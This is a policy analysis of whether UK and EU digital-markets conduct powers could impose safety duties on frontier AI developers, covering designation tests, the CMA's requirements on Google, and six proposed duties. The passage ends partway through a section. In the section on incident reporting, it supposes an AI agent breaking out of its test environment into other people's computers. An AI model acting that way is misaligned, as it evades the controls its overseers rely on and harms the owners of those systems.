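# Using Competition-Law Conduct Powers to Impose Safety Duties on Frontier AI Developers

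## What are conduct powers, and why use them for AI safety?

Conduct powers let a competition authority order a company to do something or stop doing it. They are distinct from an authority's other powers, such as blocking a merger or breaking up a firm. Authorities normally use conduct powers to stop a powerful firm from overcharging customers or shutting out rivals. In recent years, the European Union and the United Kingdom have given their authorities stronger conduct powers over the largest technology companies. Some of these companies, including Google and Meta, are also frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An authority that can already tell Google how to treat businesses in its search results might also be able to tell a frontier developer to test its models for danger, publish the results or withhold a model from release.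 Whether this would be possible and useful depends on the wording of a few statutes and on the authorities' expertise.

### Two kinds of competition rule

Ordinary competition law lets a dominant firm compete hard but not abuse its position, for instance by charging unfair prices or refusing, without good reason, to supply a rival. The authority must prove both dominance and abuse before it can fine the firm or order it to stop, and a new practice generally requires a new case. The Next Web's *UK regulator imposes new rules on Google search, including an AI-training opt-out* notes that the US cases against Google have gone through the courts in this way, with years of argument over remedies.

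Under digital markets regimes, special duties can apply to a firm whether or not it has done anything wrong. The authority must first designate the firm, which means formally finding that it meets a legal test of market power or size. According to Digital Watch's *Competition regulation*, the rationale is that bottlenecks in some digital markets lead to lasting dominance unless rules are in place first.

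The EU version is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission enforces. The Commission designates firms as "gatekeepers" for one or more "core platform services", which are listed in the Act and include search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. Gatekeepers then face a fixed list of duties, including letting other companies' products connect to key features of an operating system.

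In the UK, conduct powers belong to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law and much of consumer law. Its newer powers come from the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (the DMCC Act), whose digital markets part has applied since 1 January 2025. The CMA can designate a firm as having "strategic market status" (SMS) in one named digital activity, such as internet search, for five years. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that, unlike designation under the DMA, SMS designation brings no immediate duties. The CMA has to write the duties, called "conduct requirements", for each firm.

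The CMA's *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024) states that a conduct requirement must be of a type the Act permits and must be a proportionate way to serve at least one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. The CMA consults the public, publishes its reasons, and can change or revoke the requirement later. It imposed the first requirements on Google in June 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, they cover protection for publishers whose material is used in AI-generated answers, fair ranking of businesses in search results, and data portability.

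To impose a safety duty under ordinary competition law, an authority would have to show that releasing an untested model was an abuse of dominance, which is an odd test for a safety problem. Under the UK regime, it would need a designated firm and a requirement that fits the statute. Those conditions are still demanding, but the authority would not have to prove that the developer had already done something unlawful.

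### Six safety duties

"AI safety" is too vague a phrase to test against a statute, but six specific duties cover most of what governments and researchers want from frontier developers. Several match gaps in UK law that MPs listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), including the lack of any legal power to demand access to models, safety evidence before release, incident reports or a halt to deployment.

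1. Publish a safety framework. This is a company's written plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Sixteen companies made pledges of this kind at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) sets out the contents: the company assesses risks across a model's life, sets thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explains how its safeguards will keep the model within them, and establishes what happens if the model exceeds them. The likely readers are government testers, outside researchers, journalists and rival companies. The duty protects the public, at one remove, because those readers can hold the company to its own words.

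2. Publish evaluation results. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI, for example, rated its o1 and o3 models "Medium Risk" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The rating meant that a model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman record in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). Results like these, along with those on reliability or security, let a bank or a hospital compare models before it buys one. Users gain most directly.

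3. Test for dangerous capabilities before release. A developer might ask volunteers to plan the steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the plans. Early studies of this sort, which Ritchie and colleagues summarise, suggested that models at the level of GPT-4 (released in 2023) gave lay people a mild boost and experts none. The people whom such a test protects are the general public, most of whom may never touch the product.

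4. Give outside testers access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, tests new models before release when the companies let it in. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the reason that year when he said of developers that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework". Access protects the regulator from having to take the company's word.

5. Report serious incidents. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and gets into somebody else's computers. The developer would have to tell the regulator promptly. The EU's AI Act already contains such a duty for the most capable general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from a legal research institute, describes its value as protection against "unknown unknowns": a regulator cannot act on a danger that it has never heard of. So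 this duty, too, protects the regulator first.

6. Withhold a model whose risk is too high. If tests showed that a model could walk a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have to keep it back until its safeguards worked. The duty matters most for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. It protects the public and costs the company far more than the other five.

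### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Giving such duties to a competition authority is less odd in Britain than it might be elsewhere, because British governments have for years asked existing regulators to deal with AI. Ritchie and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, trace the policy from 2018. In the National AI Strategy of 2021, the government maintained that existing regulators should govern AI at the point of use, but admitted that they might contradict one another or overlap. In a policy paper of July 2022, it gave them a shared set of principles and told them to prefer guidance to new burdens. Its white paper of March 2023 called specific action on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) "premature". By February 2024 ministers accepted that binding rules on the most capable systems would probably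 come in time. Labour, which won the election that July, had promised such rules but has yet to introduce a bill in Parliament.

The government has kept the policy but is less confident in it. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) lists competition among the areas of law that the framework relies on, and quotes a government spokesperson who warned against assuming that the framework "will always be sufficient". In December, ministers put an international agreement ahead of a domestic law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That month Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

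The Tony Blair Institute sees merit in using existing regulators, since each knows its own sector and can adapt. It also finds that many of them lack the money, powers and technical staff, and that the public-safety risks of frontier models are a gap that needs its own legislation. The principles of 2022 and 2023 had no statutory force, so a regulator could act on them only where its own legal duties applied. For instance, the CMA can apply consumer law to AI agents, as CMA (2026) confirmed when Meta launched one in Britain. A safety requirement on a frontier developer would follow the policy in that an existing regulator would impose it, but would break with the policy's substance, which was to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

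### The case for using conduct powers

The argument starts from the fact that the powers are already law. The CMA could open an investigation into a frontier developer now, without new legislation, provided it had reasonable grounds to think the firm might qualify.

The sanctions are also large. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a conduct requirement, and Taylor Wessing gives the same ceiling for the CMA's consumer-law fines. Under the DMA, the Commission can also fine a firm up to 10%, or up to 20% for repeated breaches. Companies harmed by a breach of a UK conduct requirement can sue, so enforcement does not depend on the CMA alone.

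The CMA can also use its conduct powers on companies with headquarters abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the developers of most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". The CMA needs a link between the digital activity and the UK, and a significant number of UK users is enough. The law firm Kennedys records that the first firms to be given strategic market status (SMS), in October 2025, were the US companies Google and Apple.

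The most attractive feature of conduct requirements for safety purposes may be that they can be tailored to each company. Frontier developers differ in what they build and how they release it, and the CMA expects requirements to vary from firm to firm. A requirement can set an outcome and let the company choose the method, or it can specify the steps. The CMA can also change a requirement, after a consultation, when circumstances change, whereas a statute that fixed today's testing methods would become outdated.

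This matters more because the UK has no frontier AI law and AISI depends on goodwill. A clause the government tabled in October 2026 for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may partly change that. It would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, as *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes. The clause would cover access for testers, and perhaps some testing before release, but it would fall far short of covering all six duties.

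### Who has argued for it

No think tank, parliamentary committee or law journal appears to have published a developed proposal to impose frontier AI safety duties through digital markets conduct powers, so the case for doing so has to draw on arguments made for related purposes.

The closest proposal is an informal online essay, *The new DMCC Bill*, written while the Act was still going through Parliament. It suggests using conduct requirements to make large technology companies publish aggregate statistics about their training data, and also proposes a cap on the computing power they use. Its reasons are bias, energy use and a fairer chance for start-ups; it does not discuss catastrophic risk. The essay is evidence that an attentive reader found the bill's language broad, but it does not make a legal argument that the language is broad enough.

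The best scholarly support comes from *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), which argues that the market tends towards one producer or a handful. Training a leading model costs a great deal once, while serving each extra customer costs very little, so a developer's average cost falls as it grows. Scarce data, talent and computing power also keep newcomers out. Customers with few alternatives cannot punish poor quality by leaving, so someone has to set quality standards from outside, as with water or electricity companies. The paper treats safety, privacy and reliability as part of quality.

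This argument largely supports using conduct powers for AI safety, because it holds that market power reduces safety. However, it weakens if several strong developers keep competing at the frontier. Vipra and Korinek also give antitrust authorities the job of keeping the market open to challengers and "regulators" the job of setting the standards, and they do not say that one body should do both.

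Other work connects market structure to safety more loosely. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes a case for governing AI with the tools of antimonopoly law. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), argued that concentration can harm users and threaten national security and resilience. On that view, a competition authority has its own reasons to care about safety problems that concentration causes or worsens, but not about a model that would be just as dangerous if a small company had made it.

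Other arguments concern the use of existing law. *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), from the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, urged governments to apply existing laws to AI first and to write new ones only where strictly necessary. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view about US federal agencies, at least for the near term. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, by contrast, asked whether existing US powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, the training of models and their release. Its short answer was "no", and it placed antitrust law among the "somewhat less promising" options. However, a licensing system is much more ambitious than a duty to publish test results, so that answer applies mainly to the duty to withhold a model.

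Some commentators are sceptical. The law firm Wiggin (2024) doubted that applying the new platform rules to AI would be simple, even for competition problems. Pryor, in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, fears that competition interventions could undermine the safe development of frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues want duties much like these six, but would put a new, purpose-built regulator in charge of them.

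### Four doubts

The most basic doubt is whether safety duties fall within the CMA's mandate. The relevant part of the DMCC Act opens by giving the CMA functions "in relation to the regulation of competition in digital markets", and all three objectives for conduct requirements refer to users or potential users of the firm's service. A duty to publish evaluation results fits that language fairly well, since users need information to choose. A duty to withhold a model to prevent someone from building a weapon with it fits much less well, because the people at risk may not be users.

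Even if the mandate can be stretched to include safety, the regime may not cover the right companies. Designation depends on turnover and entrenched market power, neither of which measures danger, so a company could train the most hazardous model in the world and fall outside the regime. Google is designated for search and mobile platforms, and any requirement imposed on it must relate to those activities. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does not list AI as a core platform service, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's position is that the DMA covers AI embedded in a listed service.

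Using conduct powers may be faster than passing an Act of Parliament, but it is slow compared with the release of new models. An SMS investigation can take nine months, or twelve if there are special reasons. Work on conduct requirements can run in parallel, but Google's first requirements came about eight months after its designation in search.

The last doubt is that safety work could cause mission drift at the CMA, moving it away from the purpose, expertise and priorities for which Parliament set it up. The CMA's expertise is in markets, and most of the government's knowledge of dangerous capabilities is in AISI, which is not a regulator. According to the Tony Blair Institute in 2024, £10 million had been set aside to build up existing regulators' AI capabilities, compared with £400 million for AISI to the end of the decade. If the CMA had to judge whether a model was safe to release,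 it would need to hire or borrow people who understand dangerous capabilities, and its own staff would have less time for the competition cases that only they can bring.

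## Could a frontier AI developer be designated?

The CMA has already designated one frontier developer, Google, which it gave strategic market status (SMS) in search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. Google, Microsoft and Meta can meet the UK or EU test for at least some of their services. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable models, would be much harder to designate because both tests are based on a company's market position in a service rather than on what its models can do.

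### The UK test

Sections 2 to 8 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* set out the UK test. The CMA can designate a company only if it finds that the company carries out a digital activity linked to the UK, has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity, and has a high enough turnover.

"Digital activity" covers providing a service over the internet, providing digital content, and anything else a company does for the purposes of either, whether or not anyone pays. A chatbot is plainly an internet service. A model that people download would probably count as digital content, and training a model to run a chatbot seems to be done for the purposes of the service. The CMA could choose "general-purpose AI assistants" or "access to AI models for businesses" as the activity, because it does not have to define a market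 as it would in an ordinary competition case, by working out which products customers would switch to if prices rose. A model that a company uses only internally is harder to fit, since nobody outside the company receives a service.

The UK link is easy to show. A company meets the condition if it has a significant number of UK users, carries on the relevant business in the UK, or is likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade.

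Market power is the hardest condition to establish. The CMA must look at least five years ahead and take account of foreseeable developments. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains the standard by quoting the government's explanatory notes, under which the company's power should be "neither small nor transient". The CMA does not have to show that the power will definitely last five years, and it can use past and present conditions as evidence.

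The past was very strong evidence in Google's case. Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, its main rival Bing had less than 5%, and no traditional competitor had grown materially against Google for at least fifteen years. The CMA also found barriers that would keep rivals small, including the deals that make Google the default on phones and browsers, its stock of data and its scale in advertising. No AI company has a record like that, and ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022.

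Strategic significance is easier. The company needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- it has reached significant size or scale in the activity;
- a significant number of other businesses use the activity in their own work;
- its position would let it extend its market power to a range of other activities;
- its position lets it determine or substantially influence how other businesses behave.

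OpenAI could probably meet the condition on size, since ChatGPT received between one and two billion queries from the UK in June 2025 alone. Anthropic could argue that it has few consumers by comparison, but many businesses build its models into their own products. However, the CMA must also find market power. When ministers consulted on the regime, they accepted that size and a large number of users do not by themselves indicate a competition problem.

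Finally, the company's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Secretary of State can change either sum with Parliament's approval, but neither had changed when the CMA designated Google. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion (£273.8 billion) in 2024, more than ten times the worldwide threshold.

The way the CMA counts turnover matters more for AI companies than it did for Google. The turnover thresholds apply to a twelve-month period, and the CMA usually starts with the latest published accounts. Fast-growing companies often quote annualised revenue instead, which is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company's monthly sales rise steadily from £0.5 billion to £3 billion over a year. Its annualised revenue is then £36 billion, but its turnover for the year is only about £21 billion, which is below the worldwide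 threshold.

Such a company might meet the £1 billion UK turnover threshold sooner. Google put its UK revenue at between £10 billion and £20 billion, or roughly 4% to 7% of its worldwide total. A company with a similar share of its sales in the UK would reach £1 billion there when its worldwide turnover was between £14 billion and £27 billion.

The CMA also counts the whole corporate group's turnover, from all its activities. Google's advertising sales therefore put Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, over the threshold, while an independent laboratory with the same staff and models might fall below it. A group consists of a parent company and its subsidiaries, so Microsoft's turnover does not count towards OpenAI's, because Microsoft holds only a minority stake.

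Even when a company meets every condition, the CMA can choose not to designate it. If the CMA opens an investigation and misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate. But it can investigate the same company again, which is useful in a sector where a company that doesn't qualify now may qualify later.

### Google's AI products

The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status (SMS) in "general search services", meaning a service that searches the web for information on any subject, together with the advertising shown to its users. The designation covered AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers on the results page, and AI Mode, a tab where users can put longer questions to an AI system. Google agreed that both were part of search, and no consultation respondent argued for excluding them.

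The Gemini assistant was harder to classify. When the CMA opened its investigation, it proposed to include Gemini whenever the assistant used Google's search infrastructure. It changed its view after looking at how Gemini uses search. For a minority of prompts, Gemini writes a query, sends it to Google Search, and adds the results to the other material the model uses to compose its answer. The CMA concluded that in these cases Gemini was a user of Google Search, not part of it.

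The CMA's consumer research found that some people had begun to use AI assistants much as they would a search engine, though everyone in the qualitative study still used search engines too. Google's internal research found that people more often turned to assistants for complex questions, ideas and creating content such as computer code. Queries of all kinds to the five assistants the CMA counted equalled only 5% to 10% of Google Search's volume, and Gemini's equalled less than 1%, excluding business users. News publishers and several competition economists wanted Gemini included, while the consumer group Which? agreed with leaving it out. The CMA called the sector "relatively small, nascent, and highly dynamic" and left Gemini out for the time being.

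Those figures are from 2025 and may already be out of date. In its press release, the CMA promised to keep Gemini's position under review and said it could change the scope after a consultation. It could revise its decision notice, provided the digital activity stayed substantially the same, or open a further investigation into a similar or connected activity.

Even then, the CMA has spoken only of including Gemini's "general search" uses, which seriously limits what designation could do for safety. A dangerous-capability test might measure whether a model can write code to break into a computer system or help a novice plan a laboratory procedure. Those tasks look more like the content creation and complex problem-solving that led the CMA to treat Gemini as something other than search.

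The designation does at least involve Google's underlying AI models. Google said at launch that AI Mode used Gemini 2.0, so the same family of models has powered both AI Mode, which the designation includes, and the excluded Gemini assistant. But the CMA is interested in those models because of their role in search.

The decision would also make it awkward to designate OpenAI soon. The CMA found that ChatGPT led the market for assistants, and that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot each reached less than a quarter of regular assistant users. Those findings are a good start for a case about market power, and Vipra and Korinek's argument that the cost of training pushes the market towards a few producers would support it. But OpenAI's lawyers could reply that even a wide lead is not necessarily entrenched. They could quote the CMA's own description of the sector as new and fast-changing, and cite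 its findings that Google was well placed to respond to AI assistants and that many of the barriers protecting Google in search also hold back assistants that compete with it.

### Microsoft's business software

Under the UK regime, the CMA is now investigating whether to designate Microsoft. The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft* reports that the case follows three designations in October 2025: Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms. The investigation covers office software, operating systems for computers and servers, databases, security software and AI assistants, including Copilot. dig.watch's *CMA opens Strategic Market Status investigation into Microsoft business software* reports that more than 15 million commercial users in the UK rely on these products.

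On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Ingham's *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026) reports that the CMA based the proposal on barriers to switching and was looking at how Microsoft bundles its products and at the position of Copilot's rivals. Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026) puts the reach at more than a million businesses and public bodies. The proposal was still not final in early December. The 2 December update to the page for the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) only published the consultation responses. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide, nine months after it opened the case on 14 May, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

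A designation that included Copilot would be the first in the UK to cover a general-purpose AI assistant. But it would rest on Microsoft's strength in office software, and the CMA's concern is whether customers can choose a rival assistant. Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so the CMA would be designating Microsoft more as a distributor of frontier AI than as a developer.

Designation depends heavily on which cases the CMA chooses to pursue, as its handling of cloud computing shows. When it announced the Microsoft investigation in March 2026, it declined, at least for now, to pursue similar cases about Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called this a surprise and asked whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. Having passed over established cloud businesses,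 the CMA seems unlikely to stretch the test to reach a young AI laboratory.

### The EU test

Under the DMA, the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper only for a core platform service. The DMA has a closed list of ten kinds: online intermediation (such as marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Generative AI is not on the list.

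The company must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, and its service must be an important gateway through which businesses reach their customers. Its position must also be entrenched and durable, or foreseeably about to become so. Article 3 of the DMA sets numbers at which the Commission presumes that a company meets these conditions:

- For impact, the company has EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also provide the same service in at least three member states.
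- For the gateway condition, the service has at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU.
- For durability, the service has reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

A company that meets all these thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, and can then try to show that it should not be a gatekeeper. If a company falls short of them, the Commission can open a market investigation and decide whether to designate it based on wider evidence, such as its size, its data advantages and how hard customers find it to leave.

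Two features make the EU test easier for an AI company to meet than the UK one. First, a company with little revenue can meet the financial threshold through its market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 and Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, so both would meet that threshold. Second, the Commission can designate a company before it has secured its market position, although only some of the DMA's duties then apply.

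The Commission has recently used the route for companies below the numerical thresholds. On 8 December 2026 it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first gatekeepers in cloud computing. In June, when the Commission reached its preliminary view, The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) had reported that the two services did not meet the DMA's quantitative criteria. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* confirms that the Commission relied on factors such as size, lock-in and switching costs.

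The cloud decisions help the case for designating an AI developer by showing that the Commission will designate companies that do not meet the quantitative thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* also lists large investments in AI among the factors that reinforce the two companies' position. But it stresses that they had held a durable lead for nearly two decades, which weakens the case because no AI developer can match that. The investigations took almost thirteen months, and the companies then had another six to comply.

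### AI assistants and the DMA review

Many respondents to the European Commission's first review of the DMA wanted the law to cover AI comprehensively. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. The Commission added no category for generative AI and left the designation criteria unchanged. By then, it had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, none of them a virtual assistant.

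The European Commission's *DMA Review* describes two ways for an AI product to come under the DMA. It can be an integral part of a service the Commission has already designated, as AI Overviews are of Google Search. Or it can be a separate service of a kind the DMA lists, such as a virtual assistant. The Commission promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests or questions and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. ChatGPT fits this definition better than it once did, since it can now search the web and work with other companies' apps. A model that a laboratory sells to software developers, with no assistant attached, does not seem to fit at all.

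ChatGPT might also qualify as a search engine. The Commission already treats it as one under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online content whose definition closely resembles the DMA's. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the definition depends on whether people can search, in principle, all websites. *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT search has about 159.1 million average monthly recipients, more than three times the DMA's threshold. However, OpenAI launched the search feature only in October 2024, so it does not yet have three full financial years above that threshold, and the Commission would need a market investigation to designate it.

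The European Commission does not appear to have opened a Digital Markets Act (DMA) case on ChatGPT as of early December 2026. The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has called AI a priority and promised more investigations under the DMA. The AI themes that the Commission drew from the DMA review were access to operating systems, favouritism towards a gatekeeper's own AI, access to data, dependence on cloud providers, and cooperation between regulators. They did not include dangerous capabilities.

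### Five companies compared

The table applies both tests to the five companies. The revenue figures are for 2024 or 2025. At the exchange rate the CMA used for Google, the UK test's worldwide revenue threshold is about $32 billion.

| Company | Worldwide revenue | Users | UK test | EU test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | Over 90% of UK general search queries | SMS in search and in mobile platforms; Gemini assistant outside the search designation | Gatekeeper for services including Search, Android, Chrome and YouTube |
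| Microsoft | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | Over 15 million commercial users in the UK | SMS in business software proposed; decision due by 13 February 2027 | Gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn, and now for Azure |
| Meta | $165 billion (2024) | Facebook and Instagram each have over 45 million monthly users in the EU | Passes on turnover; no SMS investigation so far | Gatekeeper for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and advertising |
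| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | 1–2 billion UK ChatGPT queries in June 2025; 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Turnover uncertain; entrenched power hard to prove | Passes on market value; would need a market investigation |
| Anthropic | Under $10 billion (2025) | Mainly business customers | Turnover uncertain; entrenched power harder still to prove | Passes on market value; may not offer a service of a listed kind on the necessary scale |

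OpenAI and Anthropic were both well below the worldwide turnover threshold in 2025. They have grown so quickly since then that either could now exceed it, or the £1 billion UK threshold, so turnover is probably a temporary obstacle. The lasting obstacle is proving market power, which gets no easier when several laboratories are growing quickly at once.

### Market power and danger

If a company with fifty employees and sales of £5 million a year trained an openly available model further on virology data until it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the CMA still could not designate the company under the UK regime, because its turnover would be too low. Parliament intended this result, and the CMA quotes the government as saying that it introduced the turnover thresholds "to make clear that smaller firms will not be in scope".

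Small companies have already come close to the frontier. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with a tiny fraction of Google's revenue, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed nearly as well as the leading American systems of the time.

If five laboratories keep overtaking one another, none of them is entrenched, and the CMA has no basis for designating any of them. Yet a laboratory has the most reason to cut its testing short when the race to release first is close. The regime would therefore be weakest in the conditions that many safety researchers fear most. The CMA could step in if one laboratory pulled far ahead, but only once its lead looked durable.

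Other triggers track the danger more closely. A law can apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as parts of the EU's AI Act do. A developer can then tell before training begins whether the rules will apply, and nobody has to argue about market shares. Computing power is still a rough measure, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. A fixed threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models unless it is updated.

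A law can also apply once a model shows a dangerous capability in tests. This criterion is the most closely tied to the danger itself, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and a developer could avoid testing so as not to find out. It might work best to use computing power to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. The CMA could not substitute either criterion for the DMCC Act's legal test for designation. It could consider them only when choosing among companies that already met that test.

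Defenders of the competition route can reply that a regime that covers only the largest companies would still cover most of what matters, because those companies do much of the frontier development and put most AI in front of the public. The table supports the claim about distribution. Google, Microsoft and Meta have built AI into products that already have enormous audiences. But OpenAI is a large exception. Its ChatGPT was the leading assistant in the UK in 2025, and it has no designation under either regime.

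The reply is weaker for development. Google is the only one of the five that both trains leading models and has SMS, and its search designation excludes the assistant in which people use those models most freely. Meta also trains its own models, but the CMA has not investigated it for SMS. OpenAI and Anthropic are outside both regimes. The CMA might try to reach them through Microsoft, by setting conditions on the models Microsoft offers business customers. Those conditions would bind OpenAI only as far as its contracts with Microsoft did, and they would not apply to ChatGPT.

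## What may a UK conduct requirement lawfully demand?

If the CMA designated a frontier developer for its AI assistant, it could probably make the company publish its safety framework and some of its test results, but it almost certainly could not make the company withhold a dangerous model. This is because section 19 of the DMCC Act limits the purposes a conduct requirement can serve, and section 20 limits the forms it can take.

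### The two gates

A requirement must be a proportionate way to serve at least one of the three objectives in section 19 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, all of which concern users or potential users of the designated digital activity:

- Fair dealing means that the company treats them fairly and that they can deal with it on reasonable terms.
- Open choices means that they can choose freely and easily between the company's services and those of other companies.
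- Trust and transparency means that they have the information they need to understand the service and to decide whether and how to use it.

The requirement must also belong to one of the thirteen types in section 20. Five of them oblige the company to do something:

- (2)(a) trade on fair and reasonable terms;
- (2)(b) handle users' complaints and disputes effectively;
- (2)(c) give users clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information about the activity;
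- (2)(d) explain changes that are likely to affect users materially, and give reasonable notice of them;
- (2)(e) present options and default settings so that users can decide in their own best interests.

The other eight stop the company from doing something:

- (3)(a) discriminating between users in its terms or policies;
- (3)(b) using its position or its data to favour its own products;
- (3)(c) using its other activities to strengthen its power in the designated one;
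- (3)(d) pushing users to take its other products alongside the designated service;
- (3)(e) making it hard for other companies' products to work with the service;
- (3)(f) restricting whether or how people can use the service;
- (3)(g) using data unfairly;
- (3)(h) restricting people's ability to use other companies' products.

The list is exhaustive, so a requirement that fits none of these types is unlawful however useful it would be. Neither section mentions safety.

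The CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026) sets out a four-part proportionality test. A requirement must achieve its aim, be no more onerous than necessary to do so, be the least onerous of any equally effective options, and not cause disadvantages disproportionate to the aim. When the CMA chooses what to work on, it also asks whether another body could act instead. For dangerous-capability testing, the obvious candidate is AISI, although it relies on companies' goodwill.

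Before it imposes a requirement, the CMA must consider the likely direct or indirect benefits for consumers. Section 21 then requires it to give the company a written notice that identifies the digital activity, the objective, the permitted type of requirement and the expected benefits, and explains how the requirement fits with any others. The notice therefore gives the company's lawyers specific claims to challenge.

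### What the CMA has required of Google

The CMA's first conduct requirements, all for Google's search service, are the best evidence of how it reads these sections. It imposed one about publishers on 3 June 2026 and two more on 17 June. Of those two, one covers the ranking of search results, and the other makes Google provide free tools for moving people's search data to other companies (CMA, *Google search data portability conduct requirement*, 2026). A fourth, on how people choose a search service, was still a proposal when the CMA published the consultation responses on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). It could put AI assistants on Google's choice screens (Business Quarter, *CMA widens Google search choice proposals*, 2026).

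The publisher requirement matters most here because it deals with generative AI. Google copies web pages to list them in search results, and it also uses those copies in its AI products. Publishers could not easily refuse the AI use without losing search traffic. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June requires Google to give publishers controls to keep their pages out of the training of its AI models and out of "grounding", in which a model draws on web pages as it writes an answer.

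These controls extend to the Gemini assistant and to Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers, even though both are outside the search designation. They also affect training, and the CMA expects Google to apply them to new AI services during development. So the CMA believes a requirement can affect products outside the designated activity and models a company has not yet released.

However, the CMA relied on a specific link to search. Google had collected the pages through its search engine, which publishers could not realistically block, and the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) describes its focus as problems arising from Google's status in search. A model's ability to help with virology has no such link, since it would be just as dangerous if Google had only 5% of the search market.

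The closest precedent for requiring developers to publish safety tests concerns the "factuality", or accuracy, of AI answers in search. The CMA proposed that Google disclose factuality metrics, but dropped them after Google objected that this would give sensitive information to its rivals. The CMA accepted that AI answers are probabilistic and cannot always be right. It had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than its rivals', and it thought that publishing figures for Google alone could put the company at a disadvantage, because nobody could compare them with figures for other services. But it still required Google to publish an explanation of the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

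The CMA took a broader view of which benefits to count. It gave weight to the social value of people reading the news, and its *Consultation* (2026) on the publisher requirement mentioned benefits to democracy. This suggests that once a requirement serves a statutory objective, the CMA will count wider public benefits in its favour.

The ranking requirement is closer to the duties on release and incident reporting. A second CMA *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give the public at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about a change within 30 business days after it takes effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA within another 15. The CMA based the notice periods on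 type (2)(d) and the reporting on type (2)(b).

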